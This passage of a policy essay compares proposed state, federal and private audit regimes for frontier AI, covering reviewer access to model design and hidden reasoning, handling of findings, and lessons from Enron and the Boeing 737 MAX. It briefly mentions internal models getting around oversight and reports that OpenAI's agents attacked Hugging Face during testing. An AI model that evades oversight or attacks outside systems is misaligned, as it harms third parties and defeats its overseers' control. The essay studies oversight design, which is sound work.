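None of these texts mentions architecture. SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act give reviewers whatever is "reasonably necessary" for their work, so whether that includes architecture depends on what they have to judge.

An Illinois auditor would have a good argument for seeing the design if the company's framework relied on reading its models' reasoning. As in California, each framework must cover the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. But a company could cover that risk only in general terms, without mentioning the chain of thought, and argue that the auditor didn't need to know the number of loops. The law therefore gives a company that wants to keep its design secret a reason to write a vague framework.

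The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifier would be in a stronger position. It has to judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, including for internal models, and it could hardly do that for hidden reasoning without knowing the model's depth. It could ask for access to staff and systems as well as documents. A company that refused could face fines of up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could ask a court to order access. The company could still impose security rules if they were narrowly tailored to protecting its secrets.

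The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the industry complained about the auditing rules in an earlier draft. Companies have some reason to worry, because reviewers with a right to see whatever is reasonably necessary could end up seeing nearly everything. But a vaguer right of access would let the company decide what the reviewer needs.

### What happens to the findings

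Under Illinois law, an auditor might find a serious problem that state officials never read about, because the company receives the report and can remove trade secrets before publishing it and sending a copy to the state. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision giving any state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. The company must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so a court could probably order it to produce the report later. But the attorney general would first have to suspect a breach, perhaps from a copy with the evidence redacted.

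SB 315 exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests. Its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some of these reports, but the bill does not require companies to hand them over.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the licensed verifier would send a report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, at least once every six months. The company would have 14 days to describe how it planned to fix any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to state whether the plan was good enough. The company would also have to publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving the original. Officials could read the full report and the evidence behind it, and overrule redactions that went too far.

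The bill is weaker on making companies act on the review. It would fine a company for refusing access, failing to answer the verifier or misrepresenting the findings, but its list of offences doesn't include ignoring the verifier's recommendations. The Commerce Department could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but the bill doesn't attach a fine to breaking them. A company could therefore receive a damning report, reply on time that it intends to do nothing, and face no fine unless it had also broken its own framework.

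The exception is an imminent catastrophe, which a verifier would have to report to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding it. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. A design that only made a model's reasoning unreadable probably wouldn't qualify, because losing that source of warnings isn't evidence that a catastrophe is imminent.

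The bill's standard of adequacy is also loose. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. Suppose two verifiers agree that a model will bring $100 billion in benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. One passes the model because she puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5%, an expected loss of $50 billion, while the other fails it because he puts the chance at 2%, an expected loss of $200 billion. Nobody can currently measure the chance of catastrophe well enough to show which verifier is wrong.

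ARI avoids some of this by having the government set minimum standards for each type of risk and impose the penalties itself. It also suggests halting further development or deployment while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. That would give a company a strong reason to explain its architecture quickly, but it would also give an overcautious examiner a lot of power.

### The case for competing private regulators

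Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that private bodies both write the standards and check compliance with them. A government commission would license several such bodies, and each AI developer could choose one or none.

He gives several reasons for doubting that a central regulator would do the job well. Companies know more than the officials who supervise them, so the officials tend to defer to them. Groups such as teachers, doctors and lawyers have reasons to slow down AI that competes with them, and a single agency would give them one place to lobby. He also thinks governments adopt new technology slowly, while good oversight of AI will need AI.

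Ball also points out that the US agency that enforces export controls on AI chips has been underfunded and has had outdated computers, even though both parties support its work. Companies may not trust an agency with commercial secrets that it, or another part of government, could use against them. Ball thinks they would share more with a neutral private body. If he is right, architecture is the kind of secret they would disclose under his system.

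A certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. Ball compares this to the telephone network, where fraud victims can't sue the phone company over a criminal's call. The protection wouldn't apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if a model escaped from the company's own systems and harmed someone.

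That last limit is sensible, but it means the reward has little to do with hidden reasoning. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so certification wouldn't have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit. A private body could still require developers to limit looping to get certified, but a company that mainly feared lawsuits over its internal models would gain little by joining.

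The private bodies would audit each developer once a year and could withdraw its certificate. The commission would audit the private bodies, renew their licences periodically, and revoke those licences for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations. Ball would give the commission few other powers, to keep it from becoming the central regulator he wants to avoid.

#### The danger of lenient certifiers

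Competition usually improves a product because customers suffer if they choose a bad one. Here the AI company chooses the certifier, but the public suffers if the certifier misses something. A certifier might therefore attract more clients by asking fewer questions about architecture.

Ball anticipates this. If the commission revokes a certifier's licence, every developer that certifier approved loses its legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. So developers have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax, because another client's accident could end their own protection. Ball admits this is a blunt instrument.

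The threat of losing protection would probably deter obvious negligence, but it depends on the commission discovering lenient certification. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a company $50 million a year. If losing protection would cost the company $1 billion, and the chance of that is 1% a year, the expected loss is only $10 million a year. The company would do better with the lenient certifier unless the chance rose above 5%. If the commission acts only after disasters, and disasters are rare, the threat will be too weak. The commission would have to re-examine a sample of the certifiers' work.

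The commission might also hesitate to carry out the threat if one certifier served most of the industry. In a similar case in 2005, American prosecutors let the accounting firm KPMG pay $456 million over illegal tax shelters instead of putting it on trial. Many observers thought the prosecutors feared destroying another of the few large accounting firms, since one had already collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal.

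### Company audits before and after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million in 2000 to audit its accounts and another $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts in partnerships run by Enron's finance chief. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. Andersen's staff had shredded documents about the audit, and the firm was convicted of obstructing justice in 2002. It collapsed that year, and the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction.

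The law already required companies like Enron to have an outside audit, but hardly anyone independent checked the auditors. The big accounting firms reviewed one another under a program run by their own profession. Deloitte gave Andersen, Enron's auditor, a clean report around the time Enron collapsed.

In July 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work and can punish them. The act also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required the lead partner on each audit to change every five years. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors must now hire them, instead of the managers under scrutiny.

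Inspection seems to have improved audits. Some countries refused to let the board's inspectors in, so Phillip Lamoreaux, in a 2016 study, could compare foreign auditors of US-listed companies that the board could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its controls. The countries differed in other ways too, but we would expect this result if auditors work more carefully when someone may check.

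Problems remained after the reforms. In 2023 the board found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits it inspected, though it deliberately picks risky ones. Some of its inspectors left for KPMG, which obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

The safeguards missing before 2002 were independent inspection of auditors and a ban on conflicting business. SB 315 doesn't provide for inspection of auditors. It forbids an auditor and a developer to have a "financial interest" in each other but doesn't define the term. A court might decide that it covers only shares and similar investments, which would let a firm like Accenture promote a developer's products and still audit that developer.

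The FRONTIER Act would oversee its licensed verifiers more closely. The Commerce Department would write rules on their funding and conflicts of interest, revoke licences for poor work, and order new assessments to check earlier findings. But the auditors who do the annual compliance audits would not need a licence. ARI copies the accounting board most closely, and limits how much of a verifier's income can come from one developer.

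The proposals differ on when careless verifiers could be sued. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all claims arising from a catastrophe, except when their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, a small non-profit might refuse to judge a model that could do billions of dollars of damage. ARI accepts limited protection while the government examines the same risk, but would remove it once the public depended mainly on the verifier's work. Verifiers have less reason to be careful when they are protected from lawsuits, so inspections would matter more under the federal bill.

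### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees help certify new planes. From 2009, Boeing could select those employees itself. They checked designs on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for Boeing's new 737 MAX.

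The plane had new software called MCAS that could push its nose down if a sensor showed it climbing too steeply. During development, Boeing gave the software much more power over the tail and let a single sensor activate it. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed pilots would react within about four seconds. Boeing did not share the test result with the FAA, which certified the plane in March 2017.

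A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. A faulty sensor reading had activated the software in both crashes. A House committee that investigated them reported in 2020 that some of Boeing's authorised employees had known about the slow reaction in the simulator and hadn't told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

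The more familiar failure is that the reviewers depended on Boeing, which could directly influence their careers. Every AI proposal described here at least requires reviewers from outside the company, though an outside firm that wants its contract renewed may feel some of the same pressure.

FAA officials also didn't properly understand how the software had changed. They had delegated much of the work, and Boeing hadn't made clear how much more powerful the system had become. An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that better-informed FAA staff would probably have asked more questions. Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and important changes to them. The FAA must approve each employee authorised to do delegated work, and must review new critical features before delegating work on them.

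This failure could easily recur with AI architecture. A company might tell its reviewer that a model uses "limited looping", then double the number of loops during development. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier can see the design on request, but the verifier has to know there is something new to ask about. The bill's definition of a "substantial modification" concerns changes to how the company deploys a model, such as an added feature, so a redesign before release might not count. ARI would require companies to report only important changes in how far AI has automated their research, within four business days.

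The FAA also lacked officials who kept enough technical skill to question what private reviewers told them. ARI does address this, by having government examiners permanently continue to do some of the work themselves for every type of risk. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department order further assessments but doesn't require its staff to conduct any.

Either proposal could follow the aviation rule on design changes by requiring the company to send its reviewer and the agency a brief notice before training a large model with a new design.
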